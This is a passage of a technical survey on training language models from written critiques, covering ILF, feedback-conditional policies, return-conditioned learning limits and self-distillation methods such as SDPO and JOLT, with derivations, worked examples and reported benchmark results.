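$$\log p_\pi(I{=}1\mid x) = \log \sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\,p(I{=}1\mid x,y).$$

For any distribution $\rho$ over outputs, the following quantity is a lower bound on that logarithm:

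$$F(\pi,\rho) = \sum_y \rho(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,p(I{=}1\mid x,y)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

(The appendix writes $q$ for $\rho$, but here $q$ remains the distribution of refinements before any selection.) Expectation-maximisation raises the bound by alternating between improving $\rho$ with the model fixed (the E-step) and improving the model with $\rho$ fixed (the M-step). The only part of $F$ that depends on the model is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ under $\rho$, so the M-step is ordinary supervised training on samples from $\rho$.

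The method owes its reputation to a guarantee of steady improvement, which follows from rewriting the bound:

$$F(\pi,\rho) = \log p_\pi(I{=}1\mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho \,\|\, p_\pi(y\mid x, I{=}1)\big).$$

The best $\rho$ is the posterior of the current model, which makes the KL term zero. The M-step can then only raise $F$, and the new model's log-probability of quality is at least as high as $F$:

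$$\log p_{\text{new}}(I{=}1\mid x) \;\ge\; F(\pi_{\text{new}},\rho) \;\ge\; F(\pi_{\text{old}},\rho) \;=\; \log p_{\text{old}}(I{=}1\mid x).$$

The final equality holds only if $\rho$ is the posterior of the model being trained. For any other $\rho$, the right-hand side is smaller by $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, I{=}1))$, and a decline of that size is consistent with the guarantee.

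ILF obtains its $\rho$ from the longer chain of first output, critique and refinement. Scheurer and colleagues bring in the first output and the critique as extra variables and sum them out again:

$$\rho_{\text{ILF}}(y_1\mid x) \propto \sum_{y_0,f}\pi(y_0\mid x)\,p(f\mid x,y_0)\,\pi(y_1\mid x,y_0,f)\;p(I{=}1\mid x,y_0,f,y_1).$$

If quality depends only on the prompt and the refinement, the last factor can be taken out of the sum, and $\rho_{\text{ILF}}$ is proportional to $q(y_1 \mid x)\,p(I{=}1 \mid x,y_1)$. The exact E-step requires $\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,p(I{=}1 \mid x,y_1)$. When every output has some chance of being high quality, the two agree only if $q = \pi$, meaning that critiques do not change the distribution of the model's outputs on average. Useful critiques move $q$ away from $\pi$, and the M-step then fits a posterior with $q$ as its prior. The importance-sampling derivation reaches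 the same limit once $q$ is dropped from the weights.

Scheurer and colleagues argue that $\rho_{\text{ILF}}$ is better than the model's own distribution, not that it equals the exact posterior. The first output is already reasonable and the critique is assumed to be informative and of high quality, so the refinement should improve on the first output, and the reward then favours the best refinements. If this argument is right, the model can improve without an exact posterior. A flexible model matches $\rho$ after the M-step, so its outputs become more likely to be good whenever samples from $\rho$ are better on average than its own were before.

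In the running example, the starting model has a 0.85 chance of producing a high-quality output. An exact E-step would raise this to 0.956. The better refiner from the previous section, with $q = (0.75, 0.15, 0.10)$, raises it even more, to 0.980. A refiner that misreads critiques and turns most first outputs into C, with $q = (0.2, 0.1, 0.7)$, lowers it to 0.72, even though A and B still have higher rewards than C.

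The assumption about critiques is also an assumption about the refiner. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested refiners on an artificial task: remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence containing up to ten, and change nothing else. The largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and its instruction-tuned version 35.8%. No smaller model exceeded 8.2%. These models are long outdated, but most of their refinements were wrong even though the critiques stated exactly what to change.

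Scheurer and colleagues present their derivation as a parallel to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both use the same kind of bound, but the trained model has a different role in each. With the penalty, the prior $\pi_0$ is fixed and the trained model is $\rho$, so training is finished when the model equals the posterior. In ILF, $\rho$ is the distribution of refinements and the trained model is the prior. One exact round produces the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next round. The probability of quality is highest for a model that writes only the outputs most likely to be of high quality, so the derivation's objective is not maximized by a distribution of the form $\pi_0 e^{\beta R}$.

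### Learning to write under a given critique

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a feedback-conditional policy, which needs no refiner. The starting model writes an output $y$, the critic writes a critique $f$ of it, and the model learns to produce $y$ when its prompt contains both $x$ and $f$. After training, the user puts praise in place of the critique.

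Bayes' rule gives the distribution that such a model should learn:

$$P(y\mid x,f) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(f\mid x,y)}{P(f\mid x)}, \qquad P(f\mid x)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(f\mid x,y).$$

Training maximises the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x,f)$ over the collected pairs. Since each pair has probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,p(f \mid x,y) = P(f \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,f)$, this is the same as minimising

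$$\sum_f P(f\mid x)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,f)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f)\big),$$

an average of forward KL divergences, one for each critique. A flexible model with unlimited data converges to the posterior for every critique that can occur. The argument needs no importance weights, because the pairs come from the very distribution that defines the target. It also never asks how likely the critic was to write a given sentence, which nobody can calculate for a human critic. Luo and colleagues chose the forward KL divergence for this reason, since the reverse one would require that probability.

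Given praise $f^+$, the posterior is also the best model for a penalised reward of $\log p(f^+ \mid x,y)$ with $\beta = 1$. The earlier target left $\beta$ open, but here the scale is set by how often the critic praises each output. An output that is praised twice as often gets twice the weight, even if a developer would prefer a different ratio. If the critic always praises correct outputs and never praises incorrect ones, the posterior is the starting model with the incorrect outputs removed and the proportions among the correct ones unchanged.

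The guarantee covers only critiques that the critic can write for that prompt. If a critic always finds fault, pure praise has probability zero, so the loss contains no term for it, and any behaviour of the model when conditioned on praise fits the data equally well. Outputs that the starting model never produces also keep probability zero when the model is conditioned on any critique.

The restriction is tighter in real data than in the formula. Critics write free text, so a particular sentence of praise will hardly ever have occurred with the given prompt, and the network has to generalise from similar critiques of other outputs. Luo and colleagues rely on this, and compare it to an image generator that has seen pictures of bananas and pictures of surfers and can draw a surfing banana. They hope that a model trained on critiques such as "correct but verbose" and "concise but wrong" can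 likewise write something correct and concise. That may often work, but the convergence argument does not cover it.

### What praise selects

The likelihood in the formula describes how a particular critic responds, so the recovered distribution consists of outputs that this critic would praise. These can differ from the correct outputs. In an invented example, a model can give three answers to a question: A is correct, B is plausible but wrong, and C is plainly wrong. The critic praises A 90% of the time, B 30%, and C 5%.

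| | A (correct) | B (plausible, wrong) | C (plainly wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chance of praise | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.015 |
| Posterior given praise | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Posterior given praise from two such critics | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

The products sum to 0.345, the overall chance of praise. Conditioning on praise raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 52%, which is a large gain but still leaves the model wrong almost half the time. The critic is three times as likely to praise A as B, but the starting model is 2.5 times as likely to produce B as A, so the two effects nearly cancel. A feedback-conditional policy that reached these numbers would be consistent for its target, so more data from the same critic would not help.

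Conditioning on praise from two critics who err independently has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, and raises the share of correct outputs to 78%. This works because each critic praises A more often than B. Repeated praise from a critic who praises B more often would move the model towards B.

### Experiments with conditioned models

Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-base, an open model with seven billion parameters, using mathematics problems from a collection of 251,000 and a second set of general reasoning questions. For each output, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a casual comment in the style of a user and a structured one in the style of a professional reviewer, and gave a numerical score. One comparison method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains only on correct outputs. Another, GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method, here with GPT-5-nano's scores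 as the reward. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, then online rounds | 38.7 | 47.8 |

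The third row is the most direct test of the derivation. Rejection sampling trains on the starting model's correct outputs, which are samples from the posterior for a perfect critic. The conditioned model achieved about half of rejection sampling's gain in mathematics and most of its gain in general reasoning. The last row adds rounds in which the model generates outputs conditioned on praise, receives new critiques and trains again. Most of the gain in mathematics came from those rounds, in which the starting model is no longer the prior. A model trained on the reverse task, predicting critiques from outputs, did far worse, scoring 9.1% in mathematics with the same short critiques.

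The derivation requires plain samples from $\pi_0$, but the team selected its training pairs. They drew eight outputs per problem, dropped problems on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect output for the critic. Correct answers therefore had a prior of one half on every remaining problem. In the example of A, B and C, this selection would change the prior to 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, and praise would then change it to 0.81, 0.17 and 0.02. The share of wrong answers after praise would fall from 48% to 19% with the same critic. The selection also requires a way to tell which outputs are correct, although Luo and colleagues describe the method as working without verifiers or data filtering.

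They also varied the critique in the prompt on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and found that the conditioned model had learned what the critiques meant. It solved 68.5% of the problems when given full praise and 17.1% when given harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% for the starting model. When the critique called the solution correct but mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, up from 22.7% under praise. An instruction-tuned version of the same model scored between 76% and 78% whatever critique it received.

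However, the model is very unlikely to have learned the posterior. If the critic praised only correct answers, the exact posterior would solve every problem that the starting model has any chance of solving. For short answers, that is presumably far more than 68.5% of problems. Some of the shortfall may come from the critic praising wrong answers. A more basic obstacle is that the model has to solve the problem to write an answer that would earn praise. Luo and colleagues point out that the critic judges only the finished output, so its verdict cannot guide the writing step by step. Bayes' rule can define a distribution that a network of a given size cannot compute. Writing a bad answer on request is much easier, which may be why criticism changed accuracy ten times as much as praise did.

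The benchmarks do not show how close the model came, because the evaluation used greedy decoding. This method picks the most probable token at each step, so the resulting accuracy gives little information about the probabilities of other outputs. The quality of the critiques mattered somewhat. In a smaller configuration with online rounds, mathematics accuracy was 32.8% with user-style comments and 35.3% with reviewer-style comments.

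### Limits known from return-conditioned learning

Reinforcement learning researchers were already conditioning on desired results before this. They trained agents to predict the action that preceded a given return (the total reward of an episode), then conditioned them on a high return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) showed in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that with unlimited data, such an agent follows the formula above with the return in place of the critique. Its policy is the behaviour in the data, reweighted by how likely each action was to lead to that return.

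Their main theorem bounds how far the agent falls short of the return it was asked for. Suppose that the target return has at least probability $\alpha$ in the data, that rewards and next states deviate from a deterministic rule with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and that the agent lowers its target by each reward it collects. Over $H$ steps, the shortfall is then at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

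A single prompt and answer is the case $H = 1$, and the randomness comes from the critic's inconsistency. In the example of A, B and C, a user who asks for an output that is certain to be praised gets outputs that the critic would praise 60% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.345$, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee for a critic this inconsistent.

Randomness in the feedback can make conditioning favor worse outputs, not just dilute its effect. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a safe action always earns slightly less than 1, while a risky one occasionally earns exactly 1 and otherwise earns nothing. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 takes the risky action every time. The same can happen with critiques. Suppose a careful answer always receives "very good", while a reckless one receives "outstanding" once in a hundred times and "useless" otherwise.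 A model conditioned on "outstanding" will write only reckless answers. Users run this risk when they try to get the best out of a model by prompting it with the highest praise they can think of.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task with the same flaw. One action always pays 1, and two others are gambles. An agent conditioned on a reward of 1 copies a winning gamble a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average, however much data it has. They proved that conditioning reliably achieves only results that do not depend on chance outside the agent's control. They fixed this by grouping similar episodes and conditioning on each group's average return, which restored the full payoff of 1 in the gambling task. For text, this would mean collecting several critiques of each output and conditioning on the share that are favourable. In the example, only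 answer A has a praise rate of 90%, so conditioning on that rate would single it out, but this would require many more critiques per output.

Rare praise also limits the method for single answers. The second theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues concerns imperfect training. For $H = 1$ and unchanged prompts, it bounds the loss in expected reward by $\sqrt{2L}/\alpha$, where $L$ is the average KL divergence between the model and the posterior. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 when a third of outputs earn praise ($\alpha = 1/3$), training must reduce $L$ to about 0.0006 nats. When one output in a hundred earns praise, it must reduce $L$ to 0.0000005. These are worst-case figures, but the problem is general because $L$ is averaged over all critiques, so a model can fit the common ones well and the rare one badly. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*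 (2022) tested requests beyond the data and found that performance followed the requested return up to about the highest return in the dataset, then dropped sharply.

Other limits, including the factor $H^2$, arise only over several rounds of interaction. In that setting, return-conditioned agents also generally cannot combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another, even when both pass through the same situation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a fully deterministic task in which learning to prefer the better first action takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or ten billion for $H = 20$.

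A single answer differs from a long task, even though it consists of hundreds of tokens. The "situation" at each step is the entire text so far, and each token changes it in a fully predictable way. Two drafts that have diverged never return to the same text, so they have no shared midpoint at which to combine them, and the only chance event is the critique at the end. Paster and colleagues list conversation among tasks with inherent randomness. The model doesn't control the user's replies, so a critique of the whole exchange may praise a poor question that happened to draw a helpful reply. A model conditioned on that praise would learn to ask the poor question, and nothing in its training data would indicate that the helpful reply was luck.

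## Training a model without the critique to match itself with the critique

A user can prompt a feedback-conditional policy with praise, because praise requires no knowledge of the answer. But nobody can write a specific critique, such as that a summary left out the four months, until the model has answered. Such critiques are available during training but not when the model is used, so whatever the model learns from them has to work on prompts without them.

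In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher has the critique in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher without seeing the critique. The information that only the teacher receives is called "privileged information", and it may be a critique, an error message or a full solution.

### Why rewarding both attempts is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also use critiques. The model answers, receives a critique and answers again, and training raises the total reward of the two attempts. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) tested whether this training improves the first answer. Song, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on critiques of up to 200 words written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three kinds of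 generated puzzle and on the MATH500 competition problems. All columns show first attempts except the one marked "second".

| Task | Starting model | RL, one attempt | RL, two attempts | RL, two attempts (second) | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
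| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 69.2 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

On three of the four tasks, training on two attempts left first answers no better than training on one attempt did, while second answers were 17 to 45 points more accurate. The objective allows this because a model can earn the second reward by getting better at following critiques, which doesn't help when there is no critique. Song and colleagues describe the result as little gain on the first turn, which is fair relative to single-attempt training, but both methods improved greatly on the starting model. First answers were clearly better than with single-attempt training only on Binary Matrix, which asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, presumably because skills from the second attempt carried over to the first.

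### An unbiased gradient from critiqued attempts

The self-distillation method of Song and colleagues begins with importance weights, like ILF, but avoids ILF's intractable sum by using only the first output and critique that actually occurred. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x,y_0,f)},$$

and the model itself can compute both probabilities. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward of first attempts. The update for each refinement is $w\,R(x,y_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Averaging over refinements cancels the denominator of the weight:

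$$\sum_{y_1}\pi(y_1\mid x,y_0,f)\,w\,R(x,y_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)=\sum_{y_1}\pi(y_1\mid x)\,R(x,y_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)=\nabla J(\pi).$$

Refinements written with the critique therefore give an unbiased gradient for answers written without it. The identity holds for each critique separately, so it also holds on average, whatever the critic writes. It needs a stronger support condition than ILF does. The model must be able to write all the relevant outputs under each critique, whereas in ILF only the mixture $q$ had to cover them.

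With these weights, a misleading critic can slow training but cannot change its objective, which is to maximize average reward. Song and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so neither of the two targets from the first section is the unique optimum.

### Why the weights explode

A weighted average is only useful if no single sample dominates it. The effective sample size is roughly the number of samples drawn divided by the average of $w^2$. That average is 1 when teacher and student match, and it grows with the $\chi^2$ divergence between them. Over a long text, it multiplies from token to token.

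Suppose the student chooses between two tokens at every step, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the critique changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The average of $w^2$ is $0.7^2/0.8 + 0.3^2/0.2 = 1.0625$ for one token, about 430 for 100 tokens, and about $2 \times 10^{26}$ for 1,000 tokens. A developer would need that many refinements to match the precision of one unweighted sample.

The problem is no smaller in real models. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Song and colleagues found that a token's log-probabilities with and without the critique differed by only 0.13 on average. For whole answers the difference averaged 142, a factor of about $10^{62}$ in probability. A typical refinement would have a weight indistinguishable from zero, and the average would depend on refinements so rare that no training run would produce one.

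### What dropping the weights costs

Song and colleagues therefore set $w = 1$. They also subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, so that refinements worse than the baseline push the model away from themselves. The average update is then the gradient of

$$\sum_{y_1} q(y_1\mid x)\,\big(R(x,y_1)-b\big)\log\pi(y_1\mid x).$$

ILF with a reward of 0 or 1 is the special case $b = 0$, in which failed refinements have no effect.

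With full weights, the baseline introduces no bias because the subtracted term averages to zero. Without them, it does. In the three-summary example, the starting model is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ and the average reward is 0.8. Suppose critiques steer refinements towards B, so that $q = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$. If the model has one adjustable score (logit) per summary, the true gradient changes the scores of A, B and C in the proportions $+0.12$, $+0.04$ and $-0.16$. The unweighted update with $b = 0.8$ changes them by $-0.04$, $+0.14$ and $-0.10$. Both updates lower the score of C, the bad summary, but the unweighted update also lowers the score of A, which is just as good as B.

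This bias mainly affects the choice among good answers. If a prompt has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, let $p_0$ be the success rate of first attempts and $p_1$ that of refinements. When $b = p_0$, the unweighted update to the right answer's score is $p_1(1-p_0)^2 + (1-p_1)p_0^2$. This is positive whenever both rates are strictly between 0 and 1, even if the critiques make refinements worse.

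In experiments on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, the unweighted version trained more stably and reached higher accuracy than versions with weights. Song and colleagues conclude that variance does more harm than bias. However, their plot compares the unweighted version with two ways of clipping the weights to a narrow range, and clipped weights are biased too. It therefore shows that omitting the weights works better than clipping them. Unclipped weights over whole answers would hardly be practical, given the factor of $10^{62}$. ILF-style imitation of correct refinements also did worse than the unweighted version, which Song and colleagues attribute to its lack of a baseline. In all of these experiments, they added the distillation update to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, so the final model does not depend on the unweighted loss alone.

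### When a reliable teacher gives no signal

The obvious baseline is the average reward of a group of second attempts at the same prompt, following GRPO. With full weights this is unbiased apart from shrinking the gradient by a factor of $1 - 1/N$ for groups of $N$. But if all the second attempts in a group succeed, every reward equals the average and the update is exactly zero. With a success rate of $p_1$, the rewards are all equal with probability

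$$p_1^N + (1-p_1)^N.$$

For groups of eight, the size that Song and colleagues used, this is about 66% at a success rate of 95% and 92% at a success rate of 99%. The signal disappears when critiques work best, even if the first attempts are still bad.

Song and colleagues use the average reward of the first attempts instead. If first attempts succeed 30% of the time, every successful refinement enters the update with a factor of 0.7. This factor approaches zero only as the student learns to succeed on its first attempts. Without importance weights, this baseline did markedly better than the second-attempt average in the same experiments.

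### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' second method trains the model to predict the critique $f$ from $x$ and $y_0$, alongside reinforcement learning on both attempts. With unlimited data, this extra loss would fit the model to the critic's distribution $p(f \mid x, y_0)$. The loss doesn't specify a distribution over answers, so it can improve answers only through the parameters that both tasks share.

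Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques improves these shared parameters because critiques are informative even when every attempt fails. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes roughly a thousand attempts, whereas each failure comes with a critique to predict. Their proof assumes a simplified model and a fixed set of attempts, as in early training. In the experiments, critique prediction did better than self-distillation on puzzles and most mathematics tests, but worse on creative writing. A model trained this way can also critique its own drafts when it is used, although the gains level off after a few rounds.

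### Scoring the first attempt token by token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO, in which the teacher writes nothing. The student answers a question, and a program or judge returns feedback, such as an error message with the failing input. The model then reads its own answer again with the feedback in the prompt, and computes how probable each next token would now be. The loss compares these probabilities with the student's at every position $t$ of the answer $y_0$:

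$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{0,<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{0,<t})\big).$$

Here $y_{0,<t}$ is the answer up to that position, and $\pi_T$ is the same model acting as the teacher, which the optimiser treats as a constant. This is a reverse KL divergence.

In one example, a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes a version that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its answer with this feedback, its probabilities change mainly where it made the mistake. The update follows the log-ratio of the teacher's probability (with the feedback) to the student's (without it), which is negative at the mistaken token and near zero elsewhere. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same credit.

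The prompt for SDPO's teacher presents the feedback as a comment on an earlier attempt and asks for a correct solution, which should make the same mistake less likely. In a feedback-conditional policy, by contrast, a harsh critique makes bad answers more likely.

For whole answers and a fixed teacher, the reverse KL divergence can be rewritten as

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_T(y\mid x,f)\big]+H(\pi),$$

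where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the student's answers. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, has the same form. The reward is the teacher's log-probability and $\beta = 1$. If the critique favours one answer over another by a factor of three, so will the optimal student.

SDPO's gradient differs from the gradient of this objective only in that it takes the text so far as given, so an early token receives no credit or blame for its effect on later tokens. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) calls this kind of update myopic and cites a later method, β-OPSD, which restores the missing part to give an unbiased gradient for the whole sequence.

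On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO scored higher after five hours of training in three of ten combinations of task and model. These results are only partly evidence about critiques. The science and tool-use tasks supplied no written feedback, so the teacher received a correct answer from another attempt instead. In the programming tasks, the teacher's prompt includes the error message only if no attempt at the problem has succeeded; otherwise it contains a working solution.

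### The limit for a student that cannot see the critique

The loss in SDPO can reach zero only if the critique does not change the teacher's output distribution. Otherwise one student, which does not receive the critique, has to match many teachers, one for each critique. The distribution the student converges to depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The following derivation covers the simplest case, a single choice of output, with fixed teachers $\pi_f(y)$ and fixed critique probabilities $p(f)$.

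Under forward KL, the part of the loss that depends on the student is a cross-entropy:

$$\sum_f p(f)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_f\,\|\,\pi) = -\sum_y\Big(\sum_f p(f)\,\pi_f(y)\Big)\log\pi(y) + \text{const}.$$

The student therefore converges to the average of the teachers, $\sum_f p(f)\,\pi_f(y)$. When the teachers are refiners that respond to particular drafts and critiques, this average is the proposal $q$, so forward self-distillation on all refinements is ILF without selection.

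Under reverse KL, the logarithms of the teachers' probabilities are averaged instead:

$$\sum_f p(f)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_f)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big(\log\pi(y)-\sum_f p(f)\log\pi_f(y)\Big).$$

This is lowest at the normalised geometric mean, $\pi(y)\propto\prod_f \pi_f(y)^{p(f)}$. The limits below are for two pairs of teachers, each produced by two equally common critiques. The first pair is $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, and in the second pair the first teacher is more confident.

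| Teachers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (0.999, 0.001) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.97, 0.03) |

Under reverse KL, a single teacher that gives an output a probability near zero can almost rule it out, no matter how many other teachers give it substantial probability. Hübotter and colleagues found training more stable with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to forward and reverse KL. For the first pair of teachers, the limit under this divergence is about $(0.72, 0.28)$.

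Neither limit is necessarily an improvement. Suppose the student starts at $(0.7, 0.3)$ and its responses to the two critiques are exact Bayesian updates from there, for a model that expects each critique half the time. If the critic does write each half the time, the critiques reveal nothing new on average. Forward KL correctly leaves the student at $(0.7, 0.3)$, but reverse KL moves it to $(0.75, 0.25)$, making it more confident without evidence. If the critic instead writes the first critique 80% of the time, forward KL raises the student's probability of the first output to 0.82, and reverse KL raises it to 0.85. With either divergence, the justified part of the change comes from the difference between the critiques the model expected and those it received.

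In SDPO itself, the critique depends on the student's answer, so the average at a given point in an answer covers the critiques that answers with the same beginning tend to receive. This average changes as the student changes. The fixed-teacher limits therefore describe the loss's target at each moment in training, and a full training run may end somewhere else.

The average is adequate when all critiques ask for the same thing, such as shorter answers, because the teachers' outputs are then largely similar. It is of little use when each critique applies to only one problem. For example, Song and colleagues print a critique from the Shortest Path task that lists the correct squares in order. A teacher with that list can write down the route, but a student that averages over the routes for many grids has not learned to find one. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*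 (2026) cites work that attributes failures in mathematics to the student learning an average of teachers whose information is missing at test time. The problem is older than language models, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes the same "imitation gap" in robotics, where it provably produces poor policies.

### When a better-informed teacher gives the wrong signal

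A teacher with extra information can also teach the student a poor way to work through problems. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained "thinking" models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, against teachers that had the reference solution. All five models got worse on three sets of competition problems, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Experiments with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, separated the effect of giving the teacher the solution from the effect of distillation itself.

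| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger teacher, no solution | 39.2% |
| Larger teacher with solution | 35.0% |
| Own copy as teacher, with solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped only when it was not given the solution. Kaur and colleagues trace the harm to tokens such as "wait" and "hmm", which mark where a model begins to reconsider. A teacher without the solution made these tokens more likely, but a teacher with it made them less likely, because a model with the answer in its prompt has little reason to reconsider. Students trained by the teacher with the solution checked their work and backtracked less often. They did about as well as before or better under short limits on answer length, but worse when they had up to 38,912 tokens to think. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution. Instruction-tuned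 models, which write little deliberation, improved slightly on an arithmetic puzzle.

These experiments used a solution, not a critique, as the privileged information, so they do not show that critiques do the same harm. But the mechanism would apply to any critique that reveals the answer.

Other work finds that the training signal can have little to do with correctness. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* reports a study in which teachers followed the reference text more closely than correctness, and much of the supervision fell on stopwords and punctuation. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that saw only the question wrote phrases such as "the given solution", which make sense only for the teacher. Song and colleagues guarded against this by telling the model not to mention the critique in its second attempt. A teacher that only rereads an answer may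 also miss the error, because locating a mistake can require written reasoning, according to earlier evidence cited in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026).

### Judging a teacher by the update it produces

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 configurations of privileged information and found that how much the information improved the teacher did not reliably predict how much it improved the student. The contrast between teacher and student at the steps where the student went wrong was a better predictor. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that giving the teacher full solutions produced the largest KL divergence between teacher and student at all three model sizes, but did not produce the best students at the two larger sizes.

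Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, turn this idea into a definition. They call a teacher reward-consistent if its distillation update points in the same direction as the gradient of the student's own expected reward. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, and $a$ the next token. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the amount by which choosing $a$ raises the expected reward above the student's average at $s$, given that the student writes the rest without the critique. A teacher is reward-consistent exactly when, for some $\beta > 0$,

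$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\frac{\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t,f)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}-\beta A(s_t,a_t)\Big)\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=0,$$

where the average is over the student's own outputs. Errors at individual tokens are acceptable if they cancel. One way to meet the condition is to make the bracket constant across the possible tokens at each position, which gives

$$\pi_T(a\mid s,f)\propto\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big).$$

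If the whole output counts as a single choice, the advantage equals the reward minus a constant, and this teacher is the prior-weighted target whose prior is the current student.

An invented example shows how the definition handles the problem that Kaur and colleagues found. A student checks its work half the time. It is right 80% of the time when it checks and 40% when it does not, so its average accuracy is 60%. A teacher that has the solution is right 95% of the time whether or not it checks, and it checks only 10% of the time. If the student copies the teacher's checking habits but has to solve new problems itself, its accuracy falls to $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 44\%$. For this student, checking has an advantage of $+0.2$ and not checking has an advantage of $-0.2$, so with $\beta = 5$ the reward-consistent teacher would check 88% of the time.

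Computing such a teacher requires the student's advantages, which are generally unavailable. These advantages also depend on the reward, so a critique alone does not determine them. Ardywibowo and colleagues instead train the teacher on the rewards of its own answers, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the student. In the example, checking makes no difference to the teacher's reward, so the penalty would pull its checking rate to the student's 50%. The harmful signal would disappear, but the student would not learn to check more.

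Their method, JOLT, trains the teacher and the student together as one model. On the MATH benchmark it matched GRPO's accuracy while generating a thirteenth as many tokens. A version that also rewards the student directly beat GRPO by 4.2 points on MATH and by 9.9 on AppWorld, a test of tool-using agents. But the proof covers a single update to a fixed student with an ideal teacher. In JOLT the teacher's updates also change the student's parameters, and Ardywibowo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover the combined update.

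## What repeated rounds of critique and training converge to

The guarantee for a reward-consistent teacher covers a single update, and most of the limits derived so far describe a single round of training, but developers often run several rounds. In ILF's pseudocode, the newly trained model writes the first outputs for the next round. SDPO and the online stage of the feedback-conditional policy also draw their next training data from the model they have just updated. A procedure that reaches its target in one round can overshoot it in the next.

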